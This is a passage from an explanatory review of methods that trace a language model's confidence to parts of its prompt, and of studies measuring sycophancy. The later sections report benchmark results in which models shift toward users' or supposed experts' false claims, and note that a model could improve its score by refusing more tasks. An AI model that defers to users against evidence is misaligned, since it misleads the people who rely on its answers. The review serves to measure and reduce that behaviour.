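Deleting "a professor thinks it is B" removes a title, an opinion and a mention of the letter B, and also shortens the prompt. A swap, such as replacing "professor" with "student", changes one of these at a time. Suppose confidence in B is 0.60 with no remark, 0.75 when a student favours B and 0.80 when a professor does. The professor's remark raises confidence by 20 percentage points, but a student's remark raises it by 15, so only 5 points depend on the title. Changing the professor's answer from B to C would test whether the model responds to the opinion or only to the mention of a professor.

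A swap requires one extra run per alternative and no special access. The method assumes that the two versions differ only in the respect under study, which is hard to guarantee with words. For example, "student" also suggests someone younger and a less formal setting. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging over several alternatives.

The size of the effect depends on what a part of the prompt is compared with. A professor's title might raise the model's confidence by 5 points compared with a student's title, but make no difference compared with an engineer's. Sarpong and Commey call this baseline the reference and recommend that studies always report it.

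### When a claim appears twice

Deleting one part at a time gives misleading results when parts overlap. Suppose a prompt states the same claim twice. Confidence is 40% with neither copy and 70% with either one or both. Deleting one copy leaves confidence at 70%, so each copy gets a score of 0, even though the claim raises confidence by 30 points.

Shapley values avoid this result. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them, a researcher adds the parts to the prompt one at a time, records how much each changes the model's confidence, and averages these changes over every possible order. Whichever copy of the claim is added first raises confidence by 30 points, and the other raises it by 0. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 15.

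For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the model's confidence when the prompt contains only those parts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before i. Shapley values always add up to the total change, here 30 points.

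They do not reveal how the parts work together, however. Three very different pairs of parts have the same Shapley values:

| Pair of parts | Neither | One alone | Both | Deletion score, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a claim | 40% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 15 |
| Two separate reasons | 40% | 55% | 70% | 15 | 15 |
| Two halves of one proof | 40% | 40% | 70% | 30 | 15 |

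If a researcher reports only "15 points each", readers can't tell whether the two parts repeat each other, add to each other or depend on each other. Deleting one copy at a time gives zero, which correctly shows that repeating the claim added nothing, as a model should treat a copy. The zero is wrong only if a researcher reads it as the effect of the claim itself. Deleting both copies together measures that effect, which is 30 points.

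Overlap also distorts deletion scores in practice. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of models in which one member duplicates another, so removing either one doesn't change the result. Even without duplicates, deletion missed contributions that depended on cooperation. In one case, sampled Shapley values gave three roles 3, 11 and 0 points, while deletion gave them 0, 8 and 0. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which parts of a context to keep, also gives an example in which deletion fails because of redundancy.

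Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue for giving repeated text less credit, because a reader who sees credit spread over many copies may conclude that many sources agreed. Their score, RISE, measures how much a part reveals about the output once the rest of the context is known. In their example, a traveller hears "turn left" from two people, then "turn right" from a third, and turns left. They would credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. But by their own theorem, exact duplicates each score zero, since either copy makes the other redundant. Like deletion, RISE identifies parts that add something unique but misses a claim that appears twice.

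For questions about evidence, log-odds are a better unit than percentage points, which can make independent evidence look redundant. In the earlier example of two independent astronomers, confidence rises from 50% to 80% with one and to 94% with both. Deletion credits each astronomer with 14 points, which accounts for only 28 of the 44 gained and makes them look partly redundant. In log-odds, each adds 1.39 whether or not the other is present, so deletion and Shapley values agree. The two methods still disagree in log-odds when the prompt contains two copies of a claim, with each copy getting 0 under deletion and 0.63 under Shapley.

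### The cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the parts. Ten parts need 1,024 runs, and twenty need more than a million. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders for adding the parts, which takes about one run per part for each order. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing answers to passages in long contexts, notes that when the context is long, a small sample gives poor estimates and a large one takes too much computation.

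*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by calculating exact Shapley values for a simpler predictor. For each token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the model's response, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text before that token and takes a vote among the tokens that followed those passages. A set of context tokens is worth 1 if the vote picks the response token and 0 if it doesn't. Computing exact Shapley values for this vote takes time that grows only with the square of the number of tokens. The method improved the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11% to 23% on two benchmarks.

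The values are exact for the vote, but the language model may have reached its answer another way. The vote works well for names, dates and numbers that the model copies from its context, but less well for a professor's title, which may raise confidence in "Jupiter" without resembling anything in the answer.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

*ContextCite* (2024) introduced a cheaper approach that tests many parts at once. The procedure, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) set out in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, has four steps:

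1. Let the model answer with the full context, and keep that answer fixed.
2. Make several dozen versions of the context, keeping or dropping each part at random.
3. Measure the probability of the original answer after each version, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a formula that adds up a weight for each part present, and use the weights as scores.

The number of runs does not have to grow in proportion to the number of parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested fits based on 32 to 256 random deletions per answer. The method requires the probability the model assigns to a given answer under an altered prompt, so it cannot use a confidence percentage that the model states in its reply.

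It also assumes that effects add up. For the four combinations of the duplicated claim, the best-fitting formula is 47.5% plus 15 percentage points for each copy present. It predicts 47.5% with no copies, 62.5% with one and 77.5% with both. The true figures are 40%, 70% and 70%, so each prediction is off by 7.5 points. Researchers can detect such failures by predicting the effects of new random deletions and checking the predictions against the model. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects is called the linear datamodeling score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that linear formulas often do well on this test, but a formula with a good average score can still be wrong about a pair of duplicates in one prompt.

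### Attention and gradients

Other methods use the model's internal computations, so they require access to its weights. As a language model processes text, components called attention heads determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Averaging these amounts over all heads gives a quick estimate of which parts of a prompt mattered, but the estimate is unreliable because heads do different jobs. When one model answered a question about the length of a field goal, some heads attended mainly to the distances in the text and others to apparently unrelated words.

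Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn a coefficient for each head. They measure the effects of 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 training examples, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model, and choose the coefficients so that the combined attention weights predict those effects. Scoring the parts of a new prompt then takes less than half the time of one run. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the learned scores did about as well as scores fitted to many deletions, and better than the plain average across heads, which did particularly poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

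A gradient measures how quickly an answer's probability changes in response to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. Computing it takes one backward pass, the same computation used in training. In the same tests, gradients did worse than the learned attention scores. A tiny change to the numbers for "professor" doesn't turn it into another word or remove it from the prompt, so a gradient can differ greatly from the effect of deleting the word. For stronger evidence about the inside of a model, researchers change its internal values directly, which is called activation patching.

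### Probability ratios

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the real prompt with one in which a single token is unknown:

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is the answer's average probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by Bayes' rule. A token gets more weight if the model gives it a high probability after the preceding words and if it makes the following words more probable. Suppose "Jupiter" has a probability of 0.70 after "a professor thinks it is Jupiter" and an average probability of 0.50 over all the words that might replace "professor". The score for "professor" is then ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34.

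This is a swap in which the model supplies the alternatives. They fit the sentence better than a gap would, but the quality of the comparison depends on how well the model predicts what people usually write. The method needs log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the response, which are easy to obtain from a model run locally but not through a chatbot. The full computation also requires a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

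A negative score means the response would have been more probable, on average, with the token unknown. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a confused reply to a prompt containing a text headed "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. The tests covered only seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they illustrate the method but don't establish how reliable it is.

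Duplicates also cause problems here. If a sentence appears twice, a model can guess a missing word in one copy from the other. The original word then gets nearly all the weight in the average, so its score is close to zero.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for n parts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Any reading of confidence | n + 1 runs | Other parts do not cover for the missing one |
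| Swapping | Any reading of confidence | One run per alternative | The versions differ only as intended |
| Shapley values | Any reading of confidence | 2ⁿ runs, or about n per sampled order | An average over orders is a fair division |
| Fit to random deletions | Probability of a fixed answer | 32 to 256 runs in tests | Effects add up |
| Learned attention scores | Model weights | Under half a run, after about 64,000 for training | Attention predicts the effect of deletion |
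| Gradients | Model weights | One backward pass | A tiny change represents removal |
| Probability ratio | Log-probabilities of prompt and response | One run per possible token at each position | The model's predictions supply fair alternatives |

### Facts the model already knows

A passage can support an answer and still receive a score near zero because the model would have given that answer anyway. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether this happens with four methods, including ContextCite and TokenShapley. They trained models further on known texts, so that some of the context repeated facts the models had already learned. They then compared how each method ranked the parts of the context before and after training. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh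 and colleagues also tried to use the scores to distinguish facts from the context from those learned in training, but could not.

They count this as a failure, which is right if the scores are meant to serve as citations, because a user checking an answer needs the supporting passage even if the model didn't need it. As a measure of what changed the model's confidence, a low score is correct, though a rise from 98% to 99.5% looks much larger in log-odds than in percentage points.

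### Uncertainty from ambiguous wording

Some uncertainty comes from a question that has more than one meaning. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides this uncertainty among the phrases responsible. In "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", for example, ShaQ finds two ambiguous phrases. The ambiguous phrases are the players in Shapley's theory, and clarifying one corresponds to adding a part to the prompt.

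The amount to divide is the mutual information between the answer and the clarifications, meaning the average fall in entropy when the model learns what the phrases mean. For a set A of phrases, it is

v(A) = H(Y | x) − E[ H(Y | x, c_A) ]

Here x is the question, Y the answer, H the entropy, c_A a clarification of every phrase in A, and E an average over possible clarifications. If "the city" is equally likely to mean New York or Chicago, and the model is certain of a different height for each, entropy is 1 bit before clarification and 0 afterwards, so the phrase accounts for 1 bit.

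Substituting this v into the Shapley formula gives

φ_k = Σ_A [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × I(Y; C_k | x, C_A)

where I(Y; C_k | x, C_A) is the information that clarifying phrase k adds once the phrases in A are clear. The scores add up to the question's total uncertainty from ambiguity.

Mutual information can detect a switch from A to B that leaves entropy unchanged. Suppose there are two options, and one reading gives A a probability of 70% while the other gives B 70%. Each reading has 0.88 bits of entropy, but their average is an even split, which has 1 bit. The mutual information is the difference, 0.12 bits, which is above zero because the reading changes the answer.

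ShaQ assigns four tasks to language models. A localizer picks out the ambiguous phrases. A generator writes several premises for each phrase, which are statements that each fix one meaning. An answerer responds to the question under every combination of premises, and a clusterer groups answers that mean the same thing. ShaQ then calculates the entropy for partly clarified questions by averaging over the combinations already sampled. This averaging guarantees that no phrase has a negative score, which could happen by chance if ShaQ sampled each case afresh.

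All of this works through an ordinary API. Lee and colleagues used three premises per phrase and five answers per combination. With those settings, a question with two ambiguous phrases requires 45 answers, and one with three requires 135.

They tested whether the total score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones on two datasets: AmbigQA, which contains factual questions, and AmbiEnt, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These are the AUROC values, for which 0.5 is chance:

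| Method | AmbigQA, GPT-4 | AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| ShaQ | 0.658 | 0.777 |
| One ambiguity score for the whole input (ICE) | 0.607 | 0.554 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Leave-one-out version of ShaQ | 0.504 | 0.490 |

ShaQ's advantage on AmbigQA is modest and depends on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini answering, ICE did slightly better (0.646 against 0.636). ShaQ's result on AmbiEnt is stronger, though it is based on 150 examples. The formulas for ShaQ and its leave-one-out version can differ only when an input has two or more ambiguous phrases. On those AmbiEnt inputs, ShaQ scored 0.80 and the leave-one-out version scored 0.49.

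Lee and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous questions using each method's output as a guide. Rewrites guided by ShaQ's scores lowered entropy the most, from 0.375 to 0.337, and changed the fewest words, about 5.5 per question. The next best method reached 0.342 and changed about 6.5 words. In one simulated medical interview, a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark". ShaQ flagged this description, and the doctor next asked whether the phlegm contained blood.

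Neither dataset marks which phrases are ambiguous, so the main results test the total but not how ShaQ divides it among phrases. Lee and colleagues motivate Shapley values with the example of a man in a suit who walks into "the bank". If he is a bank robber, the bank cannot be a riverbank. But ShaQ writes the premises for each phrase independently and combines them all, including the robber at the riverbank. When clarifications are independent, learning one can never reduce the information in another, so the calculation also cannot represent the overlap in this example. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that meanings can depend on each other and suggest filtering out inconsistent combinations.

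ShaQ measures ambiguity, which is narrower than confidence. If a question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, every phrase scores zero. ShaQ also would not detect the effect of an unambiguous remark from a professor, even though such a remark can raise confidence by 20 points.

### Uncertainty from conflicting evidence

A model may also be unsure because its sources disagree. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that generates written explanations of such uncertainty. The model receives a claim with two or three pieces of evidence and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for these three labels.

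CLUE then selects the attention head in the final layer that matters most to the answer and finds groups of words in different texts that this head links strongly. A second model, GPT-4o in the main tests, labels each linked pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three most important pairs into a prompt for the original model, which then writes a verdict and an explanation of its uncertainty. Another version also steers the original model's attention toward these phrases as that model writes. Both versions require access to the model's weights.

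An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the model, and even a persuasive explanation can fail to do this. To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and record how much the entropy changes and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If explanations are faithful, they should mention words that change the entropy more often when the change is larger. The test statistic is the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the word is mentioned, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

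The test covered three models and two datasets, with 600 claims from each dataset. Simply asking a model to point out the conflicts gave negative correlations in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. Supplying the phrase pairs raised all six to zero or above, with a maximum of 0.089, and steering attention raised the maximum to 0.102. Human raters found CLUE's explanations more helpful and more consistent with the input.

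The improvement is consistent, but a correlation of 0.102 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The explanations mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs supplied. The test uses randomly inserted words, but CLUE is meant to explain conflicts between sources. Removing a conflicting phrase and checking whether entropy falls would test that more directly. It would also show whether attention had selected the right phrases, since a phrase can affect the verdict without making the model uncertain. The test measures changes in entropy, so it misses words that change the verdict but leave the model equally uncertain.

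### Uncertainty in the model's reasoning

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) looks for four kinds of uncertainty in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. For each kind, it uses words that express doubt and certainty to find a direction in the model's internal representations. It then measures how closely each token's representation aligns with the four directions to show which kind of uncertainty is present as the reasoning proceeds. The method requires the model's weights, but not repeated sampling or examples labelled right or wrong.

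Braun and colleagues also combine the directions with entropy into one score that predicts errors. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686. When they compared only outputs of similar length, their score reached 0.684 on Gemma 4, 0.710 on Qwen3.5 and 0.683 on Magistral 1.1, while the best alternatives reached 0.662, 0.691 and 0.636. Pushing the models' internal representations along the directions made their output hesitant even on simple questions, so the directions influence what the models write.

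U-Space adds a label for the kind of doubt and shows where in the reasoning it appears, but it does not trace the doubt to a part of the prompt. A researcher who sees "conflicting evidence" rise halfway through the reasoning would still have to delete or swap passages in the prompt to find which one caused it.

### Unnatural prompts and bad reasons

Deleting text can leave a prompt that nobody would write. If the passage is gone but the question still begins "According to the passage above", confidence may fall because the prompt no longer makes sense. Random deletions make this worse, since they typically remove half the context. Swaps can also produce odd combinations, such as a professor of Roman law quoted in a table of telescope data. Sarpong and Commey explain that when the parts of an input depend on each other, as they nearly always do in language, replacing a part without regard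 to its surroundings gives a different score from replacing it with something that fits them.

Researchers can repair the grammar after each deletion, replace the deleted text with a neutral sentence of similar length, and delete an irrelevant sentence to measure how much the disruption alone changes confidence. If removing a remark about the weather lowers confidence by 4 points, a 5-point drop after removing the professor's opinion is little evidence that the opinion itself mattered.

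With careful controls, deletion and swapping can show that part of a prompt changed the model's confidence, but not whether the change was justified. In the earlier example, a professor's title and a passage with measured rotation times each raised confidence from 0.60 to 0.95, so deletion would attribute an increase of 35 percentage points to each. Whether either increase was justified depends on the likelihood ratio for that title or passage, which comes from how often professors and such passages are right and cannot be determined from the model's response to them.

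## Experiments on what the user says

When a user writes "I think it's Saturn", a model's confidence may change for two reasons. The remark is evidence if users who make such remarks are right more often than chance. It also reveals which answer the user would like to hear. Comparing the model's confidence with and without the remark measures both effects together, so a shift toward the user's answer is sycophancy only to the extent that it exceeds what the remark justifies as evidence.

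As a rough check, a log-odds shift of s toward the user's answer on a two-way question is the right response to an independent user who is right with probability e^s / (1 + e^s). A shift of 0.2 is justified if the user is right 55% of the time, a shift of 0.4 if 60%, and a shift of 1.2 if 77%.

### Counting changed answers

Researchers first measured sycophancy by counting how often a model changed its answer when a user disagreed. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a change may be a rational response to the user's remark. Checking the new answers for accuracy helps only where a right answer exists, and misses shifts in confidence that leave the answer unchanged.

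Not all changes of answer are harmful. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) describes SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. SycEval counted about 58% of cases as sycophantic, but most of the changes were from wrong answers to right ones. Another benchmark, Syco-bench, has separate tests for behaviours such as taking the user's side in a dispute and accepting a user's delusions. Scores on these tests correlated at less than 0.3, so a model that shows little of one behaviour may show much more of another.

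In 2024, Sicilia and colleagues measured how a user's suggestions change the Brier score of a model's confidence. They found that going along with the user sometimes improved calibration. This can happen, for example, when good suggestions raise an overconfident model's accuracy to match its confidence. They also developed a correction that takes the user's behaviour into account when estimating how likely the model is to be right.

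PARROT counts changed answers and also measures token probabilities. Celebi and colleagues gave 22 models 1,302 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Each question had a plain version and one that ended with a false claim by a supposed expert, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct". The study measures confidence as the probability of each option letter, rescaled to reduce overconfidence.

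| Model | Gave the claimed answer | Switched to it | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence in right answer | Confidence in claimed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 76% | 44%, 4% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 71% | 72%, 18% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | 38% | 81%, 50% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 8% | 76%, 71% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 4% | 78%, 76% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
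| GPT-5 | 4% | 1% | 92%, 93% | no data | no data |

Celebi and colleagues emphasise the first column of percentages, which they call the follow rate. This rate includes questions on which the model had chosen the same wrong option before anyone suggested it. For GPT-5, these make up 35 of the 47 cases, so the claims changed its answer to the suggested one on only 12 of 1,302 questions.

Every claim in PARROT is false, so following one always lowers accuracy, but it can still be rational. Suppose a model assigns 72% probability to the right option and splits the rest evenly among the other three. If experienced physicians answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly, Bayes' rule puts the user's false option at 74%, so switching to it is rational if the model treats the user's introduction as true.

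Titles are easy to fake, and a test made up entirely of false claims cannot show how much trust a title deserves. A model that resists every claim may be sensibly discounting doubtful experts or ignoring experts altogether. PARROT also has no version of the claim without the title, so it does not separate the effect of the title from that of the claim itself.

Even on generous assumptions, GPT-4 was too confident in the false answers it accepted. Its confidence in them averaged 95%, compared with 87% in its right answers. The pattern across subjects is easier to defend, because a reasoner should defer more readily on subjects it knows little about. GPT-5 followed 9% of the false claims about miscellaneous world facts and none of those about elementary mathematics.

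### Whose opinion it is

BASIL separates the effect of hearing an opinion from the effect of hearing it from the user. Atwell and colleagues ask a model for the probability of an outcome X, given some evidence E, in three conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| No opinion | Suppose we know that E happens. |
| Third party | Emma believes X because E happens. |
| User | I believe X because E happens. |

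The questions have no certain answer. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation, such as a dispute between Wikipedia editors, and predicts whether it will end in a personal attack. In the others, it judges whether an action is moral or whether people would find a behaviour socially acceptable. For evidence, it gets a short scenario written by another model or, for social acceptability, the country where the behaviour takes place. The model answers with a number, so the experiments measure its stated confidence.

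The first measure is the change in log-odds between two conditions. From the third party to the user, it is

shift = ln [ p_user / (1 − p_user) ] − ln [ p_third / (1 − p_third) ]

The second measure, Bayesian error, compares the model's answer with one calculated from its other answers. The researchers ask the model separately for the probability of X before the evidence E, the probability of E if X happens, and the probability of E if X does not happen. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence the model should have in X after the evidence.

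Suppose a model gives a personal attack a 40% chance. It also gives an accusation of incompetence a 60% chance of appearing in a conversation that ends in an attack and a 30% chance in one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so after the accusation the model should give an attack a 57% chance. If it instead gives 60% when the prompt contains no opinion, 65% when Emma expects an attack and 75% when the user does, its errors are 3, 8 and 18 percentage points. In log odds, its answer rises by 0.21 from no opinion to Emma's opinion and by another 0.48 from Emma's to the user's.

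This measure doesn't require right answers, so it can be used on moral questions. It tests whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other, so a model with absurd beliefs could score perfectly. The calculated answer also leaves out the opinion, which amounts to assuming that the opinion adds nothing to the evidence.

These are the average shifts when each model gave a single answer:

| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | Total |
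|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The two steps do not add up exactly in every row, perhaps because answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. Most of GPT-4o mini's 0.40 shift came from including an opinion, no matter whose, while nearly all of Llama 3.2 1B's 1.16 shift came from attributing the opinion to the user. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made both models look sycophantic and hidden this difference.

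By the earlier conversion, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as someone who is right 54% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o mini and 76% for Llama 3.2 1B. The first two figures are plausible for a stranger's opinion. Treating the user's opinion differently from a third party's is harder to justify in any model, because a user reading the same conversation is no better placed than Emma to predict how it ends.

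Two features of the experiment make the exact effect sizes uncertain. The no-opinion prompt presents the evidence as known, but in the other two somebody merely gives it as a reason. A careful reader might trust it less there, which could hide part of the effect of a third party's opinion. The sizes also depend on how the answers are collected. When Atwell and colleagues asked for five answers to each question, Llama 3.2 1B's total fell to 0.51, with about a third coming from the third party, and GPT-4o mini's rose to 0.56.

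Stronger wording from the user clearly affected Llama 3.2 3B, raising the total shift from 0.48 with "thinks" to 1.11 with "is pretty sure". Some increase is reasonable, since people who say they are sure are probably right more often. But a shift of 1.11 is justified only if the user is right 75% of the time.

### When sycophancy reduces error

Adding opinions to the prompt increased Bayesian error for Llama 3.2 1B, from 0.307 to 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the error fell from 0.454 to 0.422 for Mistral 7B and from 0.197 to 0.184 for GPT-4o mini, which suggests that opinions don't only distort a model's judgement.

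This happens because models often respond too weakly to the evidence. If Bayes' rule gives 57% and a model estimates 45%, a push toward the user's opinion moves the estimate closer to the correct figure. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason, because the same push would have raised the estimate even if it had started at 57% or higher.

They support the explanation by splitting the cases in which the user's opinion raised confidence. Error rose where the model had already been too confident (+0.097 for GPT-4o mini) and fell where it had not been confident enough (−0.104). This split is less informative than it looks, because raising a number that is already too high always increases its error. The more useful finding is that underreaction was common enough for the two effects nearly to cancel in several models. The errors without any opinion were also much larger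 than the changes that opinions caused, so most of these models' inconsistency does not come from the user.

### Training a model to be consistent

Atwell and colleagues tried three repairs. The first rescales the model's answers after the fact. It corrects the model's initial probabilities using known outcomes, then multiplies the odds after the evidence by the same factor:

new odds after evidence = old odds after evidence × (corrected initial odds / original initial odds)

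This correction lowered Bayesian error, whereas correcting only the initial probabilities raised it. But correcting all three conditions cannot reduce sycophancy, because multiplying their odds by the same factor adds the same amount to each log-odds and leaves the shifts between conditions unchanged. In the experiment, Llama 3.2 1B's total shift barely changed, from 1.16 to 1.15.

The other two repairs retrain the model. For BayesSFT, the researchers choose the 200 answers from each task that best fit Bayes' rule when the prompt contains no opinion. They then train the model to give those answers in all three conditions. For BayesDPO, they show the model pairs of possible answers and train it to prefer the one closer to the Bayesian figure. Neither method needs people to rate the answers. Atwell and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.2 1B only:

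| Version | Third party's opinion | Further shift for the user | Total | Total with five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

BayesSFT removed most of the user's special influence, but it made the model much more responsive to third parties. With five answers per question, the model's total shift was larger than before training. BayesDPO reduced the total shift under both methods, so it is the more convincing fix. BayesSFT and BayesDPO both lowered Bayesian error, but a result from one model with a billion parameters is only weak evidence of whether the training would help a large one.

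### Sycophancy in ordinary wording

Users rarely ask for a percentage. If a manager is convinced that a doomed deal will close, a model may reply that it "might not work out but there is still hope", which goes partway toward the manager's view without endorsing it. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures this kind of shift from the wording of replies.

The experiments start with 349 claims on subjects such as nutrition, history, politics and the paranormal. For each claim, two language models write roughly 32 prompts from users who doubt it, believe it or have no view. The same two models then rate how strongly each prompt and each reply supports the claim by estimating what someone who sincerely wrote it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. If a user's message implies a price of 80 cents, the user's apparent belief is 0.80.

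For each claim, Botas and colleagues fit a line to the results:

log-odds of the reply = α + β × log-odds of the prompt

The intercept α reflects how plausible the model finds the claim to begin with, and the slope β measures how much its wording shifts with the user's. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100, with more weight on claims that have more usable prompts. If a model with a score of 28 is undecided about a claim, the belief expressed in its replies moves from about 40% to 60% when the user's apparent belief moves from 20% to 80%. With a score of 70, it moves from about 27% to 73%.

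The score should not count a model's response to new evidence, so the two models that write the prompts have instructions to leave evidence out. The same models also check every prompt, and Botas and colleagues discard it if either model finds something that could change an informed reader's mind. The models flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of prompts. In a sample of 77 prompts, they flagged one and human raters flagged five others, so the raters could not confirm the models' judgement. Keeping evidence out therefore depends mostly on how the prompts were written.

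The scores cover conversational prompts, where the user generally wants an answer to a question, and instructional prompts, where the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. Going along with the claim is often fine, as when a student asks for debating points in favour of school uniforms. Botas and colleagues therefore keep only prompts where the truth clearly matters, such as a doctor's request for a report arguing that a patient is safe to discharge.

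They tested 18 models. These are the results for the eight current flagships as of August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Inkling | +18 | +45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

Every model scored higher on instructions than in conversation. One prompt asked for a health sign based on an exaggerated figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one, so a model can complete a task without adopting its false premise. Across all 18 models, conversational scores ranged from −4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +35 for Grok 4.1 Fast. A negative score means a model's support for a claim tends to fall as the user's support rises.

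The user's view can affect a model's replies even when its average score is near zero, because opposite errors can cancel out. Claude Fable 5 scored +1 overall, but −8 on contested social science, −6 on nutrition, +17 on moral claims and +11 on the paranormal.

Zero is also not always the right score. Suppose users who lean toward a claim express 80% belief, users who lean against it express 20%, and their leanings are right 55% of the time. If their opinions are independent of what the model knows, each opinion justifies a shift of 0.20 in log-odds, which works out to a score of about 14. Botas and colleagues have a good reply for most of their claims. These concern public questions, and the model has probably already read whatever the user has, so the user's opinion adds little or nothing. The case for zero is weaker when people report their own experience.

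The main weakness, which Botas and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that never changes its mind would also score zero. Such a model would ignore a user's lab results as well as their hunches. A low score is a good sign only if the model also responds to real evidence, which requires a separate test. A model could also improve its instructional score by refusing more tasks.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the scores. Every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Changing the judge model also changed the scores, but it didn't reverse any clear difference between models. The judges' estimates correlated well with the typical human rating, at 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for prompts.

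### The model's own answer

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer that came from themselves than in the same answer from the user. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models favoured whatever the user says. The researchers showed six open models an MMLU question with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

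| Reading of confidence | Extra confidence in the model's turn, six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Chosen phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. It also appeared on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without answer options, but its size varied greatly. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

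The researchers inserted each of the four options separately, so in most cases the model's "own" answer was one it would not have chosen. The bias therefore depends on where the answer appears in the conversation, whether or not the model produced it. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's turn.

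It is somewhat reasonable for a model to favor answers in its own turn, because in ordinary use those are the answers it gave the highest probability, whereas an answer in the user's turn could be anything. But the earlier choice adds little evidence when the question is still in the prompt and the model can judge the answer directly. If the researchers inserted the answer, it is wrong to infer that the model chose it.

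Their proposed fix is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. This requires no retraining, and it lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) for all three readings:

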